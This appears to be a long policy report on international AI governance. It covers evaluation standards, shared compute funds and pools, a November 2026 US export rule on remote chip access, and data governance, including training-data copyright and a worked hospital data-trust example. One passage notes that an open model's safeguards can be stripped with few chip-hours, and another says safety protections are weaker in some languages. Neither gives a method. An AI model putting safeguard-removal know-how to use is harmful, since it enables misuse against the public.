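The usual reply is to standardise what changes slowly. ISO and IEC did this in 2023 with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibility and keeping records. It will probably stay current, but a company can follow it and still release a dangerous model. Specific tests fit better in guides like the network's, which members can revise without a formal ballot. Laws could then require companies to use a current test without naming one, though somebody would have to decide which tests are current.

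### Values inside the measurements

Technical choices can also settle political questions without anyone noticing, even choices about statistical details such as how to treat unreadable photographs. Clinics with old cameras produce more of these photographs, so a standard that leaves them out will overstate how well software works in poor districts.

In the joint tests, Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid in that setting. Vij and colleagues note that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a test that counts only explicit refusals would underrate those models. Kenya contributed fraud tasks to an evaluation whose harm categories and scoring came from elsewhere.

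In a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU undertook to take account of the social side of technology and to better understand how standards affect human rights (ANSI, *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards*, 2025). It is unclear how a committee of engineers should do this.

Countries could agree on how to measure performance and each set their own pass mark. A standard could require the company to report sensitivity both with and without the unreadable photographs, and each regulator could then decide which figure matters and how high it must be. This works well for eye disease because doctors everywhere broadly agree on what the disease is. It works less well for categories such as harmful speech, because governments define them differently and a common test would have to use one definition.

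## Cooperation on computing power, skills and funding

To do more in a joint test than write the questions, a country needs machines to run the models on and people who can operate them. Few countries have both. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. That was a rough count, and it can hardly have treated China as a developing country. Still, it helps to explain why so many proposals for an international body include cooperation on compute. The phrase covers four different arrangements:

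- Giving access: someone who already owns machines lets outsiders use them, free or at a discount. For example, a cloud company might give a Kenyan university $1 million in credits. The owner keeps the machines and can withdraw the offer.
- Pooling money: several governments or donors buy or rent machines together and divide the computing time by an agreed rule.
- Building a joint laboratory: members pay for machines and also for staff with a common research programme. Each member can send scientists and shares in the results.
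- Limiting supply together: governments agree on who may not have chips. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in restricting exports of advanced chip-making machines, mainly to slow China.

Access, pooling and joint laboratories all increase the number of people who can use advanced computing. Joint limits are meant to reduce that number, and enforcing them also requires some way to track chips. A treaty that only required a body to "cooperate on compute" could authorise it to expand use or to restrict it.

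### What $100 million buys

Renting an H100, the type of chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, has mostly cost between $2 and $4 an hour in recent years, depending on the provider and the length of the contract. At $2.50, $100 million rents 40 million chip-hours, or about 4,600 chips running day and night for a year. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation, that comes to

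(4 × 10⁷ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4 × 10¹⁴ operations) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The price makes a large difference:

| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Operations | Equivalent in Llama 3.1 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 50 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| $2.50 | 40 million | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| $4.00 | 25 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 |

Newer chips cost more per hour but usually do more work for the money, so a careful buyer might do somewhat better.

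Llama 3.1 is more than two years old, and newer models have taken much more computing power to train. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2.50 an hour, $100 million would have paid for roughly a ninth of that. Developers rarely publish such figures now, but if training runs kept growing four to five times a year, as they had until Grok 4's release, the largest runs of late 2026 would take more than 3 × 10²⁷ operations, and $100 million would cover 1 or 2% of one. Salaries and the failed experiments that come before a successful run would cost extra.

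The same money goes much further when people adapt models that already exist. Suppose a team takes an open model with 8 billion parameters and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of text in a new language. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is about 330 chip-hours, or $830. Even after fifty failed attempts, the bill would be only about $42,000. The harder part is finding the text, because most languages have nowhere near 10 billion tokens of it in digital form. The UN's scientific panel reached a similar conclusion in a brief on capacity building in November 2026. As Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports, the Panel found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. It also found that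 investment in data is the scarcest, although data has the highest reuse value.

Running models is affordable too. Forty million chip-hours would produce 36 billion answers, enough for 50 million people to ask about two questions a day for a year. This estimate assumes that each chip, shared among many users, produces 500 tokens a second when busy and is busy a quarter of the time, and that a typical answer is 500 tokens long. An international fund of this size could therefore do a lot to help people use and adapt AI, but almost nothing to help a country compete at the frontier.

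### The UN's fund and network

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It ruled out guaranteeing access to advanced compute, which it said even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire. Governments were more cautious, and in the Global Digital Compact they asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary financing, which the General Assembly would then consider, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

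He replied with a report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries with unstable electricity and few specialists to the handful that develop foundation models. The fund would begin with the two lowest tiers, where private investors see little return. It would help each country build a minimum of skills, compute, data and reusable models, and develop a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

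The report suggests initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries up a tier in two to four years. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared the money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for a small computing cluster at a university, some rented chip time and a few dozen staff.

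A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, representatives of recipient countries and others would run the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and small donors and civil society could give their views through an advisory group. The fund would publish its decisions and close once it had met its goals.

One option is to pay countries as they reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. But payment by results is riskier for the poorest countries. A ministry may miss its first target because it has no engineers, and then lose the money it needed to hire them.

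The United Nations report also lists new ways to raise money, and some of them look weak:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $1 billion a year, they would have to include $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. The report's precedent is the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid, but passengers in France, the main contributor, have to pay it.
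- Governments could make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, against which the fund would sell bonds, as Gavi, the vaccine partnership, has done. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. It brings money forward without adding to the total, however, and donors would still be paying for chips long after anyone had stopped using them. Bonds would suit buildings and power lines better.
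- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI. The country would gain only if it would otherwise have repaid.

The fund is still a proposal. Guterres asked for $3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), but donors have not pledged that amount. In July the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI". A separate, older UN fund, described in the Digital Cooperation Fund's annual report (2026), supports the scientific panel and the policy dialogue.

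This is a bad time to ask governments for funding. Official development aid fell by a record 23% in 2025 (International Health Policies, *IHP News 898*, 2026), and the UN expects its own development revenue to fall by 21% by 2027. *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that even the health fund that served as a model is $5.36 billion short, which is more than the whole target for AI. A government might reasonably decide to fund malaria nets first.

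The capacity development network is further along, because it costs less and can start with institutions that already exist. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026).

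The network plans to run training programmes, share knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure. The Advisory Body had wanted more, including fellowships at universities and companies, places to test AI systems safely, and agreed procedures for researchers without their own machines to use another centre's. The announcement doesn't specify a budget or an amount of compute. China was the only one of the 14 countries with developers near the frontier, so few members have many chips to lend.

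### Pools in Europe and India

The most developed regional pool is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the European Union and more than 30 countries buy supercomputers. A country or group of countries offers to host a machine, and EuroHPC pays up to about half the cost. LUMI, which opened in northern Finland in 2022, cost around €200 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC covered half, and a group of mostly northern European countries paid the rest. Researchers from all participating countries submit proposals to compete for EuroHPC's half of the computing time. The contributing countries divide the other half according to what each has paid.

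EuroHPC has since added "AI Factories", which combine machines with advisers for small companies. A start-up can apply through a fast track for up to 50,000 free chip-hours, worth about $125,000 at the price used above. The advisers are a sensible addition because a small company that has never used a supercomputer can waste much of its allowance.

Europe's rule of dividing computing time in proportion to each country's payments would not work for a global pool, because the countries the UN wants to help would get almost none. A global pool would need to reserve time for them, and its richer members would have to accept paying for machines that others use. EuroHPC can partly avoid this problem because the EU budget already moves money between countries.

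India's national scheme pools demand without buying machines. Private companies offer chips to the government, which subsidises the price for Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The scheme had more than 38,000 chips by the time of the summit, and users paid about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. A group of smaller countries could copy the scheme fairly easily, because they would not need a shared building and could drop a supplier that performed badly.

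The New Delhi summit produced less. Governments welcomed a charter on spreading AI resources more widely, but it is voluntary and sets no amount that any country must share. The largest sums came from companies. Microsoft, for example, said it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI in poorer countries by 2030. Most such investment goes into facilities that the company owns and whose services it sells. The host country may gain faster connections, jobs and tax revenue, but its universities will still have to pay for computing time unless the government negotiates a share.

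The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes regional hubs with shared compute, paid for through a voluntary trust fund or credits, as part of a framework that governments would negotiate. Countries using the same hub could also share languages and time zones, but the hubs would have the same trouble raising money as the global fund.

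### A CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want a joint laboratory. CERN has 25 member states, which together pay well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote on CERN's council. No European country would have built CERN's largest accelerator alone.

Proposals differ on what an AI version of CERN should do. Ho and colleagues separated the development of advanced systems from safety research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a European laboratory for trustworthy AI and estimated in 2025 that it would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, more than ten times the target for the UN fund. The European Commission has compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN, but they are mainly very large data centres for European companies and researchers, so they are closer to EuroHPC than to a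 laboratory.

The analogy with CERN is weak in several ways. Companies compete to build AI but not to discover new particles, and they pay leading AI researchers far more than an international organisation could. CERN's convention also requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work. Publishing everything about a frontier model would help anyone who wanted to misuse it, but a laboratory that kept its results secret would have to decide which member governments could see them, and rivals are unlikely to agree on that.

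A joint laboratory for safety research is easier to defend because its members could publish most of their methods for testing and controlling models, and would not need to match AI companies' spending. But they would need access to the companies' best models, and Ho and colleagues feared the companies might refuse it.

### What nuclear aid and vaccine buying can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives help as well as carrying out inspections. In two-year cycles, governments propose projects such as a radiotherapy unit or a programme to control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. The agency sends experts, trains local staff and buys equipment. Donors give roughly €100 million a year towards an agreed target, and recipients pay a small part of the cost of national projects. If the agency approves a project but has no money left for it, the project goes on a waiting list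 until a donor chooses to fund it.

Recipients promise not to use the assistance for military purposes. Users of a compute pool could be asked for a similar promise, such as not to train systems for cyberattacks. But a written promise gives less assurance with chips, which can be switched from crop forecasts to malware in minutes, than with a radiotherapy machine, which stays in its hospital and does one job.

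Gavi lowers vaccine prices by pooling the demand of dozens of countries. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys most of the vaccines. Because sales are large and predictable, manufacturers can invest in production and accept lower prices. In 2016 UNICEF secured an average price of 84 cents a dose for a vaccine against five childhood diseases, about half of what it had been paying. Countries pay a growing share as they become richer, and eventually leave the scheme.

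An AI fund would have much less influence over prices than Gavi, which buys vaccines for around half of the world's children. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, which is more than $3 billion every six days. Chip makers that can already sell everything they produce have no reason to give a small customer a discount. Joint buying would probably work better for older chips, cloud time and software, where sellers compete harder for customers. A group of thirty universities could also get better contract terms than each would get alone.

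### Machines without people

Spending on chips does little if nobody can use them. Hospitals have had a similar problem. In 2011, Lora Perry and Robert Malkin examined inventories of about 112,000 pieces of medical equipment in poorer countries and found that 38% were out of service. They pointed to a lack of trained staff, poor equipment management and unreliable infrastructure.

Data centres can also sit idle. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Inexperienced investors had built many of the facilities in a hurry, often in places with cheap power but few customers. China has plenty of engineers, so the problem was poor planning more than a general lack of skill. A donor could make the same mistake by building a data centre without first finding out who would use it.

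The Panel's November brief applies the same reasoning to AI as a whole. It finds that countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate systems, according to UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Models handle some languages badly, and in some of these their safety protections are also easier to bypass. A country that rents a good model but has no native speakers to test it may not notice either problem. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue likewise called for building capacity and "not access alone".

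Some places lack more basic things, such as internet access or reliable electricity. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that around 24% of the world's population was still offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South. With cooling, the 4,600 chips in the example above would draw about 6 megawatts around the clock. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $4.2 million a year, but diesel generators could easily cost four times as much. Countries with weak grids should therefore usually start by renting machines elsewhere, which the UN also suggests for the lowest tiers. They would give up some independence, because a foreign company or its government could cut them off.

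Skills take longer to build than data centres. If an engineer costs $50,000 a year, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, $100 million would employ 400 engineers for five years. This might do more good than spending the money on chips, but some of the engineers would leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Engineers who have no computers to work on are especially likely to leave, so a fund should pay for people and computing time together. The United Nations suggests incentives for graduates to stay and for experts abroad to help their home countries.

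It is hard to tell which training works. The United Nations report says that more than 87% of graduates of a German course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An individual official can hardly implement a national strategy, and the report does not explain how this was measured. A fund that pays by results would need better evidence, such as data on whether trained staff were still running useful systems three years later.

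### Ageing chips, tied gifts and misuse

Critics of shared computing point out that chips lose value quickly. Nvidia brings out a new generation roughly every year or two, so a machine can look old by the time a committee has chosen a site for it. Whether it makes sense to buy depends mainly on how busy the machine will be. Suppose that a chip with its share of the server and building costs $50,000, that power and staff add $10,000 over four years, and that renting costs $2.50 an hour. Four years contain about 35,000 hours. If the chip is busy for a fraction *u* of them, each useful hour costs

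$60,000 ÷ (35,000 × *u*) ≈ $1.71 ÷ *u*.

Buying is cheaper only if *u* is above about 68%. A university cluster that is busy 30% of the time would cost $5.70 per useful hour, more than double the rental price. A pool can keep its machines busier than a single university can, because its members need them at different times. Ageing is less of a problem for adapting and running small models, since old chips can still do that work. The objection is strongest against a joint laboratory trying to stay at the frontier, because it would have to buy new chips continually.

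Donors may also favour their own suppliers. The OECD has estimated that aid which recipients must spend in the donor's country raises costs by 15 to 30%, so $100 million would buy what $77–87 million could buy on the open market. Free computing credits can have a similar effect, because a start-up that builds its software around one cloud company's services will find it expensive to switch. The UN report suggests that companies could offer cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

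Governments that offer help have their own motives. Since 2025 the United States has promoted exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. China gives capacity building a prominent place in WAICO, whose founding members include Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). Competition between the two countries could help poorer countries by bringing them more offers, but only if they can compare the offers and change suppliers later. A fund could help by asking for cash where possible, valuing donated computing credits at market prices, and requiring software that runs on more than one company's machines.

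Misuse is also a danger. In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers in several European countries, apparently to mine cryptocurrency in some cases, and the operators had to take machines offline. A legitimate user could also cause harm. The usual safeguards are to check users' identities, approve each project in advance, limit chip-hours and keep records. These work well against someone who wants to train a large model, since a start-up's 50,000 chip-hours amount to about 7 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the training run for Llama 3.1.

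Ordinary checks on a shared computing pool work less well against someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open model, which can take only a few chip-hours. But that person could rent the same chips commercially for less than the price of a meal, without explaining the project, so the shared pool adds little to this risk. The checks should become stricter as the allocations grow.

### The American rule of November 2026

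A shared pool of computing power of any size would need advanced chips, and most of these fall under American export law wherever they are. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had for several years been able to rent them in other countries, but the United States restricted this on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

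According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

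In a pool of 4,600 H100s, Chinese companies could therefore use about a sixth of the chips before the suppliers needed a licence. The provision covers companies, so it may not apply to a Chinese university or ministry, though other controls might. The embargoed group also includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti and South Sudan. Their companies are unlikely to need hundreds of chips, but any they used would count towards the same total.

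The rule is awkward for the type of pool the UN has in mind. The Advisory Body wanted to support "distributed and federated" development, in which centres in several countries work together. Under the rule, data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system count as one. Ten small hubs in ten countries could together exceed the threshold even if each were far below it. They could avoid this by working separately, but then an idle machine in one country could not take over work from a busy one in another.

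Location also matters, because the rule restores licence requirements for sending advanced chips to several groups of countries. It adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Of the 14 countries that had nominated institutions to the UN's capacity network by February, at least five (Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam) now face licence requirements. In the five newly added countries, qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt, subject to reporting. Microsoft could therefore open a regional hub in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian university could. That strengthens the suppliers that a pool was supposed to reduce dependence on.

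A UN pool could exclude Chinese companies or cap their use, but China helped to found the capacity network and would probably object. The pool could serve them with Chinese chips instead, but would then have to maintain two sets of hardware and software. Or it could apply for licences, which would give one government a veto over parts of an international programme. Data centres that already provided significant compute to the restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. A pool could not avoid the requirement by installing the chips first and admitting these companies afterwards, because later changes of use can also trigger it.

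A narrow exemption for public computing pools that check their users and publish their allocations would solve much of this problem. It would do the United States little harm if no company could use enough chips to train a large model. The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

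## Data governance and shared data

A country that has rented its chips still needs something to train on. The material often exists, but the hospitals, archives and broadcasters that hold it may have no right to share it, or no reason to. Data governance is the general name for the rules and institutions that settle who may use what. In discussions of AI, it covers four separate matters:

- Personal data: what may an organisation do with information about identifiable people? A hospital, for example, needs a legal ground, such as consent, before it reuses a patient's X-ray.
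- Data crossing borders: may the X-ray leave the country, and on what conditions?
- Rights over training data: may a developer train a model on somebody's novel without permission or payment?
- Shared data: who will record, clean, store and maintain data that others can use? This is a service more than a rule. One form is a data commons, which holds data for shared use under agreed rules.

International forums already exist for privacy, trade and copyright. Privacy law is mostly national, but the OECD has had guidelines since 1980, and the Council of Europe has a binding convention that countries outside Europe can join. Several trade agreements in North America and around the Pacific protect data flows, but *The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cover only some UN members. The World Trade Organization has a much larger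 membership but has trouble reaching decisions. A two-day meeting of its General Council ended without settling what to do about a lapsed moratorium on e-commerce duties (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, handles copyright.

No international institution manages shared data the way existing ones handle privacy and copyright law, so this is the data governance function best suited to an international AI body. The body could also write standard contracts and agree on how developers record the origin of their training data. If it tried to rewrite privacy or copyright law, it would mostly repeat old negotiations with less expertise.

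### The global AI data framework

The interim report recommended that governments develop rules for AI "in step with data governance" and encourage data commons. Much of a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a regulator who examines only the finished model may find problems too late to prevent them. If a model for reading X-rays was trained on data from few African patients, testing can reveal the weakness but can't fix it. The UN AI Advisory Body noted that around half of the leading health datasets come from about a dozen organisations, all but two of them in North America.

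The final report turned this principle into a proposal for a global AI data framework with three parts:

- Definitions and principles for training data. Countries might agree, for instance, on what "anonymised" means.
- Common standards for recording where training data came from and how developers used it.
- Ways to exchange data. These include marketplaces for anonymised data, model agreements (ready-made contracts that the parties can adapt) and data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms set by the people or organisations that contribute the data.

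The Advisory Body suggested that the UN Commission on International Trade Law might start the process. That commission writes model laws for parliaments to copy, and more than 80 countries have based legislation on its model law for electronic commerce. The data framework would grow in a similar way, as voluntary contracts and protocols are gradually added.

The framework would not create new rights over data or settle how existing rights apply internationally. That makes it easier to agree on, but a model contract can't authorise a transfer that national law forbids. The Advisory Body also hoped to prevent a race to the bottom, in which countries attract developers by loosening their rules. A voluntary text would do little to prevent this, because those countries could ignore it.

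### The UN working group

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted three days after the final report came out, governments asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group rather than creating the framework themselves (paragraph 48, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*). They encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly by the session that opened in September 2026. The group may recommend principles, ways to connect national data systems and share the benefits of data, and options for safe transfers across borders.

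It has 27 governments as members, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Rwanda, and 27 members from outside government. Eight of these come from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from the technical community.

In the first draft of the terms of reference, CSTD (2025) envisaged at most five meetings and a report with detailed proposals. The members discarded the draft at their first meeting, in May 2025, and started again. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes the main disputes:

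- The United States argued that data governance is a matter for national governments, so the group should share information and build skills, not write universal principles. It also opposed mentioning the Sustainable Development Goals, which Brazil, Canada, Indonesia and others wanted to keep.
- The Gambia and civil society members wanted the text to deal explicitly with imbalances of power.
- Many members wanted the report to record disagreements. The United States replied that even a summary of dissent needed everyone's consent, which would have let any member keep a dispute out of the record.

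The members compromised on the last point. When they cannot agree, the chair may add a note that sets out the competing views without calling either one the majority's.

Progress has been slow. The original timetable ended in April 2026, but the members first discussed a draft of their progress report in June, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). They were due to meet twice more, in September and on 4–5 November, to continue work on it. The deadline is flexible, since the Assembly's session runs until September 2027. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that promotes the use of data for development, quotes the draft's statement that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". Few people would dispute this, but it leaves open practical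 questions such as how a hospital may use its X-rays.

The American objection deserves some sympathy, because voters can hold their own government responsible for a privacy law but not a UN working group. The objection applies less to model contracts and technical standards, which no country would have to adopt.

### The right to train

Countries disagree about whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Japan's law broadly allows training without permission. In the EU, owners can reserve their rights, and commercial developers then need a licence. In the United States, the courts decide case by case. In June 2025 a judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the case.

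An EU-style opt-out works only if the software that collects web pages can recognise it. A novelist in Nairobi would need a notice that a Californian developer's software can read. WIPO's *Framework for the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Technical Exchange Network (TEN)* (2026) sets up a network of technical experts from companies, universities and civil society to work on such problems. The network must meet at least four times a year. Possible topics include watermarks, machine-readable preferences, tracing a model's output back to its sources, and removing the influence of particular works from a trained model. Applicants whose jobs are mainly in law, policy or lobbying normally can't join, and governments can comment at a public meeting once a year.

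This keeps the discussions practical, but the network does not set policy or build the tools itself. Even if everyone adopted the same notice, developers would have to obey it only where national law required them to.

Paying authors is harder than recognising their wishes. Suppose a developer put $100 million into a fund for everyone whose text it had used, and divided the money by length. Llama 3.1 trained on 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens, and a novel has perhaps 130,000, so a novelist's share would be

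$100 million × (1.3 × 10⁵) ÷ (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ $0.83.

A fund could pay more for valuable works, but somebody would have to determine which works improved the model. It may therefore be easier to agree on a price before training, when the owner can still refuse.

### Four hospitals and a data trust

Medical data raise most of these problems at once. Suppose hospitals in the United States, Germany, China and Kenya want to train a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and set up a data trust to manage the pool. The figures are invented:

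| Hospital | X-rays | Tuberculosis cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40,000 | 100 |
| Germany | 30,000 | 100 |
| China | 20,000 | 800 |
| Kenya | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Consent requirements differ by country. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, the American hospital can share the X-rays without asking anyone once it has removed 18 kinds of identifying detail. In Germany, an X-ray with a code instead of a name usually remains personal data, at least for anyone who could obtain the key to the code, so the hospital there needs explicit consent or a research exemption. Kenyan law requires consent before anyone processes health data abroad. The trust could ask for consent everywhere, but the American hospital would then have to contact 40,000 people, and those who answered might differ medically from those who did not.

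The trustees could admit a university that develops tuberculosis software and turn away an insurer, but they could not easily put all the X-rays in one place because China and the US both restrict transfers of health data. China requires a government security assessment before an organisation sends sensitive data on more than 10,000 people abroad in a year. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted commercial deals that would give Chinese organisations health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even with the names removed. Both hospitals exceed these thresholds. A legal dispute could also leave the trust unable to obey both countries' laws, because an American court might order it to produce X-rays stored in China, while China's Data Security Law forbids giving them to a foreign court without official approval.

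**Training.** The hospitals could avoid some of this by moving the model instead of the X-rays, a method called federated learning:

1. A coordinator sends the same model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays.
3. The hospitals send back only the changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them, usually giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the X-rays, and sends out the new version.
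5. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

In 2021 Ittai Dayan and colleagues reported that 20 institutions around the world had used this method to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, and that the shared model clearly outperformed those trained at single sites. But in the tuberculosis example, the usual weights would give the Kenyan hospital 10% of the influence although it has two-thirds of the cases, so the coordinator would probably need to change the weights. The method also does not guarantee privacy. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data warns that models trained on data without names can still re-identify people. European regulators decided in December 2024 that whether a trained model is anonymous depends on the case, so lawyers might treat the parameters as personal data.

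The hospitals should agree on how to share the benefits before training, while the Kenyan hospital can still withdraw. If a company pays the trust $1 million to use the finished model, dividing the money by number of X-rays gives the Kenyan hospital $100,000, and dividing it by number of tuberculosis cases gives it about $667,000. Neither rule is obviously right, and neither pays the people who labelled the images. The hospitals might also agree that every contributor can use the software for free, which could be worth more to Kenyan patients than the fee.

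A German patient can withdraw consent at any time, though this does not make earlier training unlawful. Deleting the patient's X-ray from the hospital's records does not remove what the model learned from it, and the American hospital may no longer know which X-ray belongs to whom. The trust could handle withdrawals by retraining its small medical model every three months without the patients who had left, which is realistic if a training run costs, say, $2,000. Retraining a large language model the size of Llama 3.1 would cost about $66 million at the rental price used earlier. No developer will do that for one person, so the right to withdraw has almost no practical effect on models of that size.

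A UN model agreement could spare the hospitals much of the work of drafting terms on purposes, fees and withdrawal, but it couldn't lift the Chinese or American limits. Health ministers might be better placed to negotiate exceptions for research, but campaigners who followed the World Health Organization's board heard mostly cautious statements with few commitments, according to Transform Health's *Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting*.

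### Free flow and sovereignty

Such limits are part of a wider dispute over how freely data should cross borders. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Data governance* argues that rules requiring companies to keep data in the country raise costs and make it harder to compete abroad. The companies consulted for the OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust* asked above all for coherent and predictable rules. Patients with rare diseases could also benefit from free flow, because a country of 5 million people has only about five cases of a disease that affects one person in a million, far too few to train a model.

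Supporters of data sovereignty want each country to decide what happens to its people's data. They fear that foreign companies will profit from the data and that foreign governments will read it. Since 2018 American law has let investigators demand data from American cloud companies even if it is stored abroad. In December 2025 a Kenyan court suspended the transfer of health data under a $2.5 billion aid agreement with the United States, after a consumer group argued that it threatened patients' privacy. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data says that uniform rules on data flows could deepen existing inequalities.

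Some governments have mixed positions on the free flow of data across borders. The United States promoted it for years, but in 2023 it withdrew its support for free-flow rules in trade talks, and it now restricts data transfers to China.

Data sovereignty is most convincing as a right to set conditions on the use of data. For example, a country could require foreign users to pay, protect privacy and accept the jurisdiction of a local court. A requirement to keep data in the country is less convincing, because if a foreign company runs the local data centre, that company's government may still be able to reach the data. Many countries also have few data centres to choose from. ODET, the UN's digital office, puts Africa's share of global data centre capacity at well under 1% in its *Submission to the CSTD 30 Request for inputs* (2026), and warns that countries cannot fulfil commitments to control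 data locally without the means to store and process it.

Conditions on data transfers are also hard to separate from benefit-sharing, as the Kenyan hospital's position shows. The working group has assigned the two subjects to different tracks, but Gurumurthy (2026) argues for working across them in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*.

### Who gains from open language data

Speech recordings are a simpler case than medical scans because people can make them specifically for sharing. Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project started in 2017, asks volunteers to read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. By early 2024 it had about 31,000 hours of speech in 124 languages, and volunteers had checked about 20,000 of those hours. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had more than 2,000 hours, far more than most European languages. The American chip maker Nvidia used the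 Kinyarwanda recordings to train a speech recogniser. It gets roughly one word in six wrong on test sentences from the same collection, which is accurate enough for searching an archive but not for taking down a prescription.

The Malawi Voice Data Commons is smaller and has a more specific purpose. According to ODET, the organisers started from almost nothing and collected "thousands" of recordings. People in rural areas can now report an emergency by calling a free number from a basic phone. Software trained on the recordings transcribes the call and sends it to district officials. The organisers keep the training recordings separate from the emergency calls, which they normally delete after use. Grants have paid for the system so far, and ODET considers the move to permanent funding the main risk for all the commons it examined.

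The case for opening such data to everyone is that speakers of neglected languages need better products, whoever makes them. Anyone may use the Common Voice recordings, and Nvidia released its Kinyarwanda model for others to use. A start-up in Kigali could build on both for free.

Critics answer that large developers gain the most because they have the chips, engineers and customers to make use of whatever data becomes public. Participants in ODET's consultations made a similar complaint about AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at an Indian university that publishes much of its work. They said it had benefited greatly from public language data without giving enough back. Resentment therefore extends beyond foreign companies.

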